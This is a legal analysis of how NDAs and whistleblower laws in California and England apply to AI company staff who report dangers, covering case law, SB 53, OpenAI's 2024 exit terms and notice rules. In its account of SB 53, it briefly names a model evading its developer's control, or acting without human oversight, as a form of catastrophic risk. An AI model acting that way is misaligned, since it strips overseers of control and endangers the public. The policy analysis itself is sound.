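A court in California or England would probably refuse to enforce an NDA against an employee who confidentially reports a crime to a regulator. It might well enforce the same NDA against an employee who gives unpublished test results to a newspaper, especially in California. The hardest cases involve a model that is dangerous but legal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all backed down before any court ruled on their clauses, so the answers rely on general contract and whistleblower law.

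### Reporting a breach of law in California

An employee who reports wrongdoing risks dismissal and a lawsuit for breaching the NDA. The employee can answer the lawsuit with the public-policy defence, arguing that the public's interest in the disclosure outweighs the contract. Whistleblower statutes deal mainly with dismissal and other retaliation.

California's courts have accepted the defence for reports to regulators. In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), an appeal court refused to enforce an agreement that barred a securities customer from telling anyone, including regulators, about the facts behind it. A broker-dealer had admitted that the clause was meant to keep the customer quiet, according to an extract on the legal research site Trellis.

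A later case shows how much enforcement depends on who receives the information. Charles Erhart, an auditor at the online bank BofI, gave confidential information to federal regulators, sent some to his mother and put some on his girlfriend's computer. BofI also accused him of leaking to the *New York Times*. In 2017 a federal trial court in California ruled that public policy clearly outweighed the confidentiality agreement for his disclosures to regulators, according to the legal site JD Supra. The law firm Littler reports that the court also let Erhart keep his defence for the information he sent to his mother and put on his girlfriend's computer. Erhart said he sent it to his mother for safekeeping because he feared something might happen to him or to it. His girlfriend never looked at the information on her computer.

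The court rejected his defence for the alleged leaks to the newspaper. It relied on *Tides v. Boeing*, in which a federal appeal court had held that a securities whistleblower law did not protect employees who went to the press. Other judges don't have to follow the trial court's ruling, but an AI employee in California who wants to talk to a journalist can cite little against it.

The main statute for these employees is California Labor Code section 1102.5. It forbids retaliation against someone who reports a violation to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. It also protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. An employer that retaliates may owe the employee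 a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation on top of other remedies.

The version on the legal site FindLaw, current to January 2025, also covers people who make such reports as part of their job. This matters for safety testers, whose job is to find problems. Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that other states don't consistently protect reports made as part of a job, so an employer there can argue that a tester was just doing routine work.

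Section 1102.5 also forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents a protected report, but it does not mention contracts. LawAI thinks that similar wording in SB 53 probably wouldn't cover an NDA that a company agreed with one individual. But an NDA that every new recruit signs looks much more like a policy. Marcie Hamilton, a former manager at the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs, argued that Juul's standard NDA amounted to a policy of restricting speech and whistleblowing. A federal judge let her case go ahead in January 2021 (National Law Review, 2021), which meant only that she could try to prove her claims.

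### When the evidence contains a trade secret

Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who reveals trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act fills part of this gap by giving employees, contractors and consultants immunity under both federal and state trade secret law when they confidentially report suspected violations (text in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*). The immunity does not excuse breaking into a computer system to get the evidence.

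Another limit is that the immunity refers only to liability under trade secret law. A company could still sue for breach of the NDA, and the employee would then need the public-policy defence. The immunity also does not stop the company from dismissing the employee.

Employees can often avoid the problem by leaving trade secrets out of what they report. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a company's method of testing a model might be a trade secret, while the finding that the model is dangerous might not be. An engineer could tell a regulator what the test found without explaining how the company ran it.

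Taking documents is riskier than describing them. Daily Journal's *What confidential documents may a whistleblower take*, an article for lawyers, called federal law on this "murky at best" and said California had not decided the issue. Some courts have dismissed employers' claims over the documents, some have considered whether the employee took a reasonable amount, and others have let the claims proceed. An engineer who copies a whole project folder to prove one point takes a bigger legal risk than one who copies a single report.

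### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 protects only reports of violations, so it may not help someone who thinks a lawful release is dangerous. In Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, nobody could be confident before the disaster that the company had broken the law, though a creative prosecutor might find a crime afterwards because American criminal law contains some very broad offences. Bullock and Arnold compare this with Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear until courts ruled. Judges at first treated some of its successors as lawful, and the Supreme Court reversed those rulings only in 2005.

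The engineer in that example has one advantage, because the company lied publicly about its test results. Misleading customers or investors can be illegal even when releasing the model is not. OpenAI staff made a similar argument in a 2024 complaint to the SEC, alleging that the company had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. As Wilson and colleagues point out, this argument wouldn't work against a company that had made no commitments. Its employees could therefore have less protection than those at a company that breaks its safety promises.

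Judge-made law doesn't reliably fill the gap. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states that forbid employers from firing someone for a reason that violates public policy, but say courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statutory violation. LawAI describes a wider range of outcomes and thinks even a lawyer would often struggle to predict the result.

Some states have broader statutes. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and New York's law uses a similar test. An engineer in a company's New York office may therefore have protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacks. California's SB 53 narrows the difference for some catastrophic risks. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes these risks as those that threaten 50 lives or $1 billion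 in damage.

None of this gives AI employees a general right to go to the press. Even Ganz and Koch, who want much stronger whistleblower laws, advise American legislators against protecting public disclosures because doing so would be "unprecedented in the US". They may overstate this, since federal employees can sometimes lawfully talk to journalists, but AI employees have no comparable right.

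### Workplace conduct and severance agreements

American law gives more protection to people who talk about their working conditions. California Labor Code section 232.5 forbids employers to make staff sign away the right to disclose information about those conditions. It does not cover trade secrets and other proprietary information, according to the text on the legal site CounselStack. The 2019 law described earlier also stops employers from using contracts to hide unlawful acts in the workplace. These rules apply whoever hears the information, so an employee can tell a newspaper about harassment. They are much less useful to someone with a safety concern, because a model's capabilities are not obviously a working condition.

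Federal labour law has a similar limit. Under section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, non-supervisory employees may discuss their pay and conditions, including safety at work, and act together to improve them. This applies whether or not they belong to a union, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering these employees a severance agreement with overbroad non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. A year later, OpenAI was still giving departing staff an agreement with a lifetime ban on criticism. Offering it to non-supervisory staff was arguably unlawful, even if they never signed.

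The decision still stood in late October 2026, but it may not last. On 3 March a judge who hears cases for the Board applied it against the employer Valley Radiology, according to CDF Labor Law's *Non-Disparagement Severance Clause Restrictions Persist In The Second Trump Administration, For Now* (2026). On 7 April the Board itself applied it in another case. Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) explains that the Board declined to reconsider the decision because it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent.

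That obstacle disappeared in August, when the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, as Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reports. On 26 August, the Board's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, published a list of precedents to challenge, and severance terms were the first topic on it. According to Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026), Carey had already asked the Board to overrule the decision in the Valley Radiology case. The new majority overturned its first precedent in September, but that precedent concerned employees who lose their temper, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

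Overruling *McLaren Macomb* would not necessarily make every severance term lawful. In the brief, the NLRB General Counsel objects that the decision treats vague or broad wording as if it explicitly waived employees' rights. The General Counsel proposes a narrower test, under which Valley Radiology's confidentiality term would be lawful but its non-disparagement term would still be unlawful.

For AI safety, the exact test may matter less than whom and what the Act covers. A senior researcher who manages a team may count as a supervisor and have no rights under section 7. An ordinary employee would probably be protected if they complained that the safety team works dangerously long hours, but would have a much weaker case if they told the public that a new model helps people plan cyberattacks.

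### Were OpenAI's 2024 exit terms void?

Ordinary contract law offers another way to challenge a non-disparagement clause. During the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers, a lawyer argued in the forum post *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* that the terms were "completely unenforceable", with two caveats. The lawyer was not licensed to practise in California or Delaware, and was relying on press reports without having seen the contracts. The argument rests on general principles of contract law, but a court would probably start from those principles.

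The lifetime ban on criticism would have surprised staff, because OpenAI's earlier documents reportedly required them to sign a "general release", which people normally understand as only a promise not to sue. Staff who had agreed to sign a release had therefore not agreed to the ban, and OpenAI could not add it just by putting it in the form.

The second part of the argument is that OpenAI gave nothing in return for the promise. An American employer can usually impose new terms on current staff because it could otherwise dismiss them, so keeping them on counts as giving them something. It can't offer continued employment to someone who is leaving. OpenAI also couldn't pay for the promise with equity the employee already owned. Jacob Hilton said he received nothing else for signing, which fits this argument well.

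OpenAI could have answered both parts. A contract can define "general release" more widely than usual, and courts presume that people have read what they sign. Judges sometimes make allowances for people who could not realistically negotiate, but the post doubts that OpenAI's sought-after staff would qualify.

Courts also don't usually ask whether the two sides exchanged things of equal value. OpenAI might therefore have made the agreement enforceable by promising not to disparage the employee in return, a trick the post says would work. The mutual agreements that OpenAI left in force in May 2024 were therefore the most likely to bind.

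OpenAI could also have pointed to the founding papers described earlier, which gave it broad power to take back equity or block its sale. If that power was valid, employees who signed got something valuable in return, OpenAI's agreement not to use it. If the power was invalid, OpenAI was offering employees only what they already owned. The outcome might have depended more on those papers than on the non-disparagement clause.

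The case for freedom of contract underlies these technical points. Adults may accept money to keep their opinions to themselves, and some would rather have the money. If courts refused to enforce such promises whenever the criticism might interest the public, companies would stop paying for them, and departing employees would lose something they could sell. This argument is convincing when an employee negotiates generous severance with a lawyer's help, but much weaker when someone must sign within days to avoid losing pay already earned.

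On the reported facts, the employees' best argument seems to be that they got nothing in return for their promises. The post is less confident about people who had already signed, but signing does not normally make a one-sided promise binding. However, California courts presume that a written contract rests on a valid exchange, so the employee would have to prove otherwise. One reader guessed that a California lawyer would charge a few thousand dollars for an opinion, which is very little compared with equity worth millions.

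Winning on this point would not have freed staff to reveal secrets, because they had signed a separate confidentiality agreement on joining, in return for a job at OpenAI.

### How English law differs

English law gives more protection to an employee who knows about a danger that breaks no law. Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers information that tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, if the worker reasonably believes that disclosing it is in the public interest. These include a breach of a legal obligation and a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be illegal, and it can arise abroad, so a researcher in London could report a risk from a release in California. A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a crime by making it.

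Section 43J makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The section covers settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, and it leaves the rest of the agreement in place.

Whether section 43J applies depends on who receives the information. A worker who tells their employer, or a lawyer while getting legal advice, does not have to meet any further test. A worker who goes to a regulator must choose a "prescribed person" (a body on an official list) and must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's listed remit and that the information is substantially true. Members of the House of Commons have been on the list since 2014 for every matter it covers.

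Disclosures to anyone else, including journalists, can also be protected. Under section 43G the worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. At least one of these must also apply:

- The worker reasonably expects the employer to punish them for telling it or a prescribed regulator.
- No prescribed regulator covers the matter, and the worker reasonably expects that someone would hide or destroy the evidence if the employer found out.
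- The worker has already told the employer or a prescribed regulator substantially the same thing.

Finally, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. These include who received it, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", section 43H removes the three alternative conditions but still requires the disclosure to be reasonable.

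The list of regulators is the weak point for AI staff because Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for one in July 2026. The government's AI Security Institute tests models but depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A worried researcher would have to fit the concern into the remit of a body that Parliament created for another purpose, such as workplace safety or data protection.

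Section 43J voids a non-disparagement clause only where it would prevent a protected disclosure. Sofia Liguori's lifetime promise not to disparage Google, for example, could not stop her from making such a disclosure, but her public criticism of Google's military contracts may not have been one. She would have to show that she had disclosed information about a danger or a breach, and Google could reply that she had given her opinion of deals that were already public.

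A further reform will void NDAs that prevent workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. It takes effect in 2027 and won't apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026) explains that some "excepted agreements" will remain valid, on conditions the government was still consulting on in spring 2026. The reform doesn't cover employees' concerns about dangerous AI models.

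### Who may hear what

In the table, "protected" means a fairly clear rule forbids retaliation for the disclosure, including suing to enforce the contract. "Uncertain" means the answer depends on the facts or the law is unsettled. "Unprotected" means no such rule exists, so an otherwise valid contract term is probably binding. Where California and England differ, the table gives an answer for each.

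| Who is told | A breach of law | A serious but lawful danger | A trade secret that shows a breach | Plain criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Protected | California: uncertain. England: protected | Protected | Unprotected |
| A regulator | Protected | Uncertain | California: uncertain. England: protected | Unprotected |
| A legislator | California: uncertain. England: protected | Uncertain | California: uncertain. England: protected | Unprotected |
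| A journalist | California: unprotected. England: uncertain | California: unprotected. England: uncertain | Unprotected |
| The public | California: unprotected. England: uncertain | California: unprotected. England: uncertain | Unprotected |

The table leaves out the special American rules on working conditions and workplace misconduct. Its English entries on breaches of law cover only those within the remit of the regulator or member of Parliament who hears about them.

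Disclosing trade secrets to a Californian regulator is marked "uncertain" because the federal immunity should defeat a trade secret claim, but section 1102.5 may not protect the employee's job. An employee has no protection in either jurisdiction for disclosing a trade secret outside the company if it shows no breach or danger. Disclosure to legislators is marked "uncertain" in California because section 1102.5 clearly covers testimony to an official inquiry but may not cover a private letter to one member.

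Plain criticism is an opinion about the company that reveals neither a breach nor a danger. It is "unprotected", but not necessarily a breach of contract. A former employee who never signed a non-disparagement clause may criticise the company freely, as long as they reveal nothing confidential.

### A researcher who tells a regulator, then a newspaper

Suppose a researcher finds that a new model can help people plan attacks on hospital computer systems. The company publishes an accurate summary of the tests, decides the risk is acceptable and releases the model. It has broken no law. The researcher thinks the decision is reckless and sends the full results to a regulator in confidence. After three months without a reply, the researcher gives them to a newspaper.

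In California, the report to the regulator is already a legal risk. Neither Section 1102.5 nor the immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies, because the researcher has no violation to report. SB 53 might help if the danger is large enough. Otherwise the researcher would have to persuade a judge that public policy protects a confidential warning about hospitals even when nobody has broken the law. A judge might well be sympathetic, but no clear precedent guarantees that protection.

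Going to the newspaper is much riskier. The researcher would rely on the defence that failed for Erhart's alleged leaks, and would have no breach of law to report. The company could dismiss the researcher and sue for breach of the NDA, and could add a trade secret claim if the results contained any secrets. Having tried the regulator first would not bring the disclosure within any of these protections, though it might win the researcher some sympathy.

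In London, the order of the reports matters. The information qualifies because an attack on a hospital endangers patients. If the researcher first went to a regulator whose listed remit covers that danger, that report is protected and also meets one of the conditions for going to the newspaper. A report to a body that is not on the list doesn't meet that condition. An email to a manager before the release would have met it, and the researcher wouldn't have needed to find the right regulator.

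The researcher must still show that going to the newspaper was reasonable. The three months of silence, the continuing release and the threat to patients would all support the researcher's case. Handing over instructions that readers could use to attack a hospital, or accepting payment for the story, would weaken it. If a tribunal found the disclosure reasonable, section 43J would void the NDA for that disclosure. If it didn't, the NDA would have been binding all along, and the researcher would find this out only after publication.

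So a Californian researcher who decides not to talk to a newspaper may have understood the contract correctly. Much of AI employees' caution about the press probably comes from terms that are or might be enforceable, and telling those employees their rights would confirm some of their fears. A survey that attributed all of this silence to unenforceable terms would exaggerate the problem.

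## Does telling workers their rights undo the effect?

Learning the law changes what people expect a court to do, but a term they have signed still influences them. A notice requirement is a legal duty to tell workers about their rights or that a term is invalid. It is meant to correct what workers believe about the contract without changing the contract itself. One sentence can do this for a void noncompete. An NDA is harder to explain because it is binding for some disclosures and not for others, and for some nobody can yet say for certain whether it is binding.

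### What employers have to tell workers

Since May 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has required employers to tell workers about the immunity it gives for confidential reports. According to the Act's text on GovInfo, employers must put the notice in any new or updated contract that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, including contracts with contractors and consultants. They can describe the immunity in the contract or refer to a separate document that explains how to report suspected violations.

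An employer that omits the notice pays no fine, but if it later sues that worker under the Act, it cannot recover its legal fees or exemplary damages, which are extra damages meant to punish deliberate theft. In *Xoran v. Luick* (2017), a federal court in Michigan denied a company both for this reason, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*. This penalty does little for an engineer who has never heard of the immunity and stays silent, because the employer has nothing to sue over and so loses nothing by omitting the notice.

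California's AB 1076 made it unlawful to include a void noncompete in an employment contract, and gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell each affected worker in writing that the clause was void. While the bill was before the legislature, the state's Attorney General estimated that about 45% of businesses still put noncompetes in their California employment contracts, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023). The duty to notify covered current staff and anyone employed after 1 January 2022, and employers had to send the notice to both their postal and email addresses, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*. An employer that failed to send it risked a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Haynes Boone's *California Doubles Down on Its Non Compete Prohibition*.

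SB 53 extended the approach to AI in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must give covered employees "clear notice" of their whistleblower rights under the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text on FindLaw, a company can keep a notice posted in its workplaces, as long as it gives new staff an equivalent notice and remote staff one periodically. Or it can write to each covered employee at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge the notice.

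The section sets no separate fine for failing to give notice. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), puts the penalty for breaching California's whistleblower protections at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A $10,000 penalty would be trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Covered employees can also sue, according to the National Law Review.

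Other places are adopting similar duties. According to a guide by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires either a workplace notice or a yearly written notice, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI models promise to tell workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy.

### Do employers comply?

Some lawyers have openly discussed ignoring the trade secrets notice. In Adams Drafting's *Whistleblower Immunity*, the contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams writes that he wouldn't bother with it for an employer that includes confidentiality terms only out of routine. He also reports another lawyer's view that state law might still provide the remedies an employer loses by omitting the notice, and that the notice could encourage someone stealing secrets to invent a whistleblowing claim. The second worry is weak, because the immunity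 applies whether or not the contract mentions it and doesn't cover passing secrets to a competitor.

Federal contractors must inform their staff in writing about whistleblower protections, and audits of this duty are not encouraging either. While the rule was a pilot programme, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies had left the required clause out of some contracts and that some contractors did not know about the duty. Years later, the U.S. Department of Education OIG (2024), the department's internal watchdog, found that the department still did not always include the clause and had no process for checking whether contractors had told their employees. A few AI companies with large legal departments will probably do better at giving notice, but their staff may not understand it.

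Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the California letters, and a good one would be hard to do. The state also made it unlawful to include a void noncompete in a contract at about the same time, so comparing job changes before and after the letters would not isolate their effect. A researcher could compare people who left an employer just before 1 January 2022, who were not owed a letter, with people who left just after. But by February 2024 both groups had been gone for about two years, and many of their noncompetes would have expired.

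AALRR's *Complying with the Notice Requirement of Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 16600.1* (2024) pointed out that employers also had to work out which clauses their notices should cover before any court had interpreted the new provision. This was difficult even though California's law on noncompetes is unusually clear. A similar notice about NDAs would be harder to write because it would have to explain which disclosures each NDA could still forbid.

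### Does learning the law change how people treat fine print?

The most detailed evidence comes from consumer contracts. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) ran four studies about people who sign a contract after a seller has lied about its terms. In the main example, a car dealer tells a customer, William, that a payment plan has no fees. William signs the contract without reading it, and it charges him $2.99 for every payment.

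In the first study, laypeople were more inclined than people with legal training to think that William had consented to the fees and that a court would enforce them. In the second, including the fee in the contract made people less willing to sue, complain to the management or even post a bad review.

In the third study, which separated the effect of the lie from the effect of the written contract, 151 people rated how far customers were bound to pay, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the car-loan case, the average was 4.34 when the contract disclosed the fee and nobody had lied, and 4.04 when the dealer had lied as well, a difference that could be due to chance. When the dealer had lied and the contract did not mention the fee, the average fell to 2.05. What the contract said affected people's judgments much more than whether the dealer had lied to get William to sign it.

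In the fourth study, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers tested whether information about the law helps. They recruited 300 people online and gave all of them William's story. One group saw a contract that disclosed the fee, and another saw a contract that did not mention it. A third group saw the contract with the fee and then read a short explanation that a court in William's state might release a buyer who had relied on a seller's lie, even if the written contract contradicted the lie.

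| Response | Fee in contract | Fee in contract, law explained | Fee not in contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would resign themselves to the fee | 65% | 26% | 30% |
| Would take some action | 38% | 68% | 74% |
| Would take legal action | 15% | 52% | 45% |
| A court would make William pay (1–7) | 5.25 | 3.29 | 2.77 |
| William consented to pay (1–7) | 4.15 | 3.53 | 1.78 |

The explanation removed about four-fifths of the written term's effect on what people expected a court to do, but only about a quarter of its effect on whether they thought William had consented. So people can learn that a term may not be binding and still feel the signer agreed to it. This would help explain why employees in Prescott and Starr's experiment still gave some weight to a noncompete after learning it was unenforceable.

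Even so, people's stated willingness to act recovered almost completely, with only an explanation that a court "may" help. That is encouraging for NDAs, because an honest notice about an NDA would often have to be just as tentative. General awareness of the law had much less effect. Of all those who saw the fee and got no explanation, 62% said when asked afterwards that someone in William's position might be able to escape the contract. Most of those who got no explanation were still resigned to paying, so some people must have held both views.

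William had much less to fear than an AI employee does. He could complain without risking his job or savings, and he stood to get his own money back. The study also measured intentions. Its main results left out the 2% of people in the information group who did not accept what they had read about the law. The researchers warn that the information was probably more noticeable in an experiment than it would be in a public campaign. They recommend combining education with enforcement by public agencies, because some people will stay discouraged even when they know the law.

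### How to write a carve-out that people can use

Many contracts deal with whistleblowing in a single general sentence. The one below is invented but typical.

> *Nothing in this Agreement limits any right the Employee may have under applicable law.*

This is accurate, and it may help a company in court, but an engineer learns nothing from it unless they already know what rights they have. Companies can also make mistakes when they copy details from a statute. The contract database Law Insider shows a paragraph, used in 28 contracts, in which the agreement itself "provides civil or criminal immunity" for disclosing trade secrets. Only the law can give immunity from prosecution, and a worker who knew that might doubt the rest of the paragraph.

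Adams Drafting recommends quoting the Defend Trade Secrets Act directly, which avoids mistakes, and using the heading "Whistleblower Immunity" instead of an uninformative one like "Defend Trade Secrets Act Notice". But the quoted passage is dense and covers only trade secret claims, so an engineer cannot learn from it whether the company could sue for breach of the NDA.

Company policies can be more specific and still leave doubts. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy protects disclosures to any agency "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations". That clearly includes a securities regulator, but it may not include a government institute that tests AI models and enforces nothing, even though such an institute might understand the danger best.

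A company in California could replace the vague sentence with this:

> *You may report a suspected violation of law, or a serious danger to public health or safety from our models, to any US federal, state or local agency, such as the California Attorney General or the Securities and Exchange Commission. You may include confidential information that the agency needs to understand the report. You do not have to ask us or tell us. You may also discuss the matter in confidence with your own lawyer.*
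>
> *For example, you may report that we published a false test result, or that a model we plan to release can help people attack hospital computers, even if releasing it is legal.*
>
> *If you have reasonable cause for concern, we will not sue you, dismiss you, cancel your equity or exclude you from a share sale because of the report, even if you turn out to be wrong.*
>
> *This paragraph does not let you publish confidential information or give it to journalists. You keep any wider rights the law gives you, such as the right to speak publicly about harassment at work. This paragraph overrides our other agreements with you.*

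| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Names recipients | The engineer knows where to go. "Such as" keeps the list open, so nobody should take it as complete. |
| Allows relevant confidential information | Otherwise staff might think they could report only what is already public. The limit discourages them from sending a whole project folder. |
| Removes any need to ask or tell the company | A consent requirement, like the one that whistleblowers alleged at OpenAI, exposes the person before they have reported anything. |
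| Gives examples | Staff can compare their own case with a concrete one. |
| Includes lawful dangers | California law leaves many of these reports uncertain. The company settles the matter by giving permission. |
| Rules out specific penalties | Employees may fear losing equity more than they fear a judge. |
| States what remains forbidden | Staff don't mistake the paragraph for permission to go to the press. |
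| Overrides other agreements | An engineer with an offer letter, an NDA and equity papers doesn't have to work out which one prevails. |

Two of these changes do more than tell workers their rights. When the company allows workers to report dangers that break no law and promises not to block share sales, it gives up powers it might otherwise have. A law that required only notice could not force the company to give them up. A company unwilling to make these two promises could leave them out and keep the other changes, but it should then explain that the law may not protect workers who report a danger that breaks no law.

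Specific wording has drawbacks too. It is longer, a list of agencies goes out of date, and a company with staff in London would need a different version because English law protects some disclosures to journalists. A state could take on some of this work by publishing a model notice. California's Labor Commissioner already does this for another notice of workers' rights, which SB 294 requires employers to hand out every year as a separate document, according to the law firm Tucker Ellis. A model notice for AI staff would also stop each company from choosing the least informative wording that complies.

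### When should workers hear about their rights?

The trade secrets notice usually reaches people when they are hired, which is when it is least useful, because they have no concern to report yet and a stack of other forms to sign. Few recruiters in the field experiment read the page with the noncompete, and probably no more of them would have read a carve-out there.

Departure is a better time to tell workers their rights, because they may be about to sign new promises and will no longer see office posters. SB 53's yearly notice goes to employees, so someone who left two years ago may have only an old copy. AB 1076 did better by requiring letters to former employees. A separation agreement that restricts confidential information should also contain the trade secrets notice, but someone with seven days to sign also needs time to get advice.

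Ideally, people would hear about their rights just as a concern arises. The noncompete in the field experiment had a detectable effect only after a reminder shortly before the rival wrote again, so a reminder of rights may also work best close to the decision. But a company doesn't know when an engineer starts to worry. If concerns arise at random through the year, the latest yearly notice will be about six months old on average. An engineer who asks the company about the NDA could reveal the concern. Transformer notes that OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

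Companies could send the notice of rights when a dangerous-capability test ends, before a major release, and with every reminder to staff of their duty of confidentiality. Guides from outside the company also help, since employees can read them privately. METR's guide lists who may receive a report under SB 53 and gives examples of violations, such as false statements about catastrophic risk or a breach of the developer's own published safety policy.

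### What a notice cannot fix

An employee who understands the law may still be unable to afford a lawsuit. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to someone who sues successfully under its whistleblower section, but that does not pay for the defence of an employee whom the company sues first for breaching an NDA. A notice could at least tell employees where to find help. METR's guide mentions a defence fund, run by the group LASST, that contributes to legal expenses, and lawyers who offer free consultations.

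A notice also does not protect workers from sanctions the company can impose without going to court. Correcting a mistaken belief about the law does little for someone whose company might stop them from selling their shares, as the worked example with invented numbers showed. Better wording would not change that unless the company also promised equal access to share sales.

An accurate notice of workers' rights will be uncertain wherever the law is. The Institute for Law & AI points out that "covered employee" under SB 53 could mean almost anyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. Contractors are probably not covered, although AI companies often use them to test models. A covered employee must also judge whether a single incident could do enough harm to count as catastrophic under SB 53. The company can print that threshold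 on a poster, but an engineer would still have to decide whether an ambiguous test result meets it.

A precise notice might even discourage some people from reporting. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* welcomes SB 53's effort to remind staff of their rights, but warns that the law's narrow scope could have a further chilling effect. A product engineer who reads that the protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only people with safety duties may conclude that they have no protection. But California's general whistleblower law still covers them if they report a violation to the government, including a violation of SB 53, so the notice should mention both laws.

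### Why require notice anyway?

Notifying workers of their rights costs a company little, because it already has its employees' addresses and usually employs lawyers who know the rules. Even after giving notice, the company can still enforce the lawful parts of an NDA. This may be why AB 1076 passed the California Assembly 80 to 0 and had no known opposition when it reached the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

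A notice from the employer also has an advantage over the same information from a researcher or campaign group. Some workers fear the company's response more than a court ruling, and a signed letter gives them something to show if the company later threatens them. In the field experiment, recruiters were more likely to apply for a rival's job once the first firm had released them from their noncompetes. A release goes further than a notice, but the result suggests that workers listen when the company itself tells them they are free to act.

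LawAI argues that reducing uncertainty would probably bring more whistleblowers forward, including some whom the law already protects. A notice of rights can help these protected workers most. It can help a California engineer much less if the engineer wants to warn a regulator about a danger that breaks no law and falls below SB 53's threshold, because the law gives that engineer no clear right for the notice to describe.

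## Does voiding the terms by statute help?

California's noncompetes have been void since 1872, yet employers there still use them and workers still obey them. A law voiding NDAs for safety reports could similarly have little effect on behavior, because an engineer who had signed one would still have the same contract and probably the same mistaken idea of what it forbids.

California's noncompetes are an imperfect comparison. A second law voiding them would add little, because workers there already have the right to join a competitor. An engineer who wants to warn a regulator about a dangerous but lawful model may have no such right, since a court might enforce the NDA. A statute that voids the NDA for that warning would create the right. But the NDA's ban on the warning would then be unenforceable, and employees may keep obeying it until they learn of the change and trust it.

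New laws seem to change behaviour. Job changes rose after Oregon and Hawaii restricted noncompetes, and online reviews became more critical after three states narrowed NDAs. Those laws were in the news, and some employers may have rewritten their standard contracts in response. For most of its history, California's rule on noncompetes had neither news coverage nor rewritten contracts to help it.

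In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a ban on retaliation helps the employee with $2 million in shares far more than voiding the term does. With the same risks as before, going to a regulator has an expected cost of $425,000 for this employee. If a statute voided the term, and this removed any chance of losing in court and halved the chance of a lawsuit, the cost would fall to $410,000. If the statute also banned retaliation, and this halved the chance of a blocked share sale, the cost would fall to $210,000. For an employee without shares, voiding the term would by itself reduce the cost from $25,000 to $10,000.

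### What SB 53 does to contracts

SB 53 added a whistleblower section to California's Labor Code that applies to developers of the most powerful models. It forbids them to make, adopt, enforce or enter into a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making certain disclosures. The final law mentions contracts explicitly. When LawAI doubted whether SB 53 would reach an individual NDA, the legislature had not yet passed it.

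The protection covers information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows either that the developer has violated SB 53, for example by breaking its own published safety framework, or that there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not need proof.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

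- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The employee may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or state legislators.

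Only staff with safety duties count as covered employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A product engineer who comes across the same test result as a safety researcher has to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected violation of law.

Section 1102.5 doesn't mention contracts, but SB 53 forbids developers from making contracts that would prevent a covered employee from disclosing what section 1102.5 protects. A safety researcher who reports ordinary fraud therefore has a clearer defense against an NDA than a colleague in sales who isn't a covered employee.

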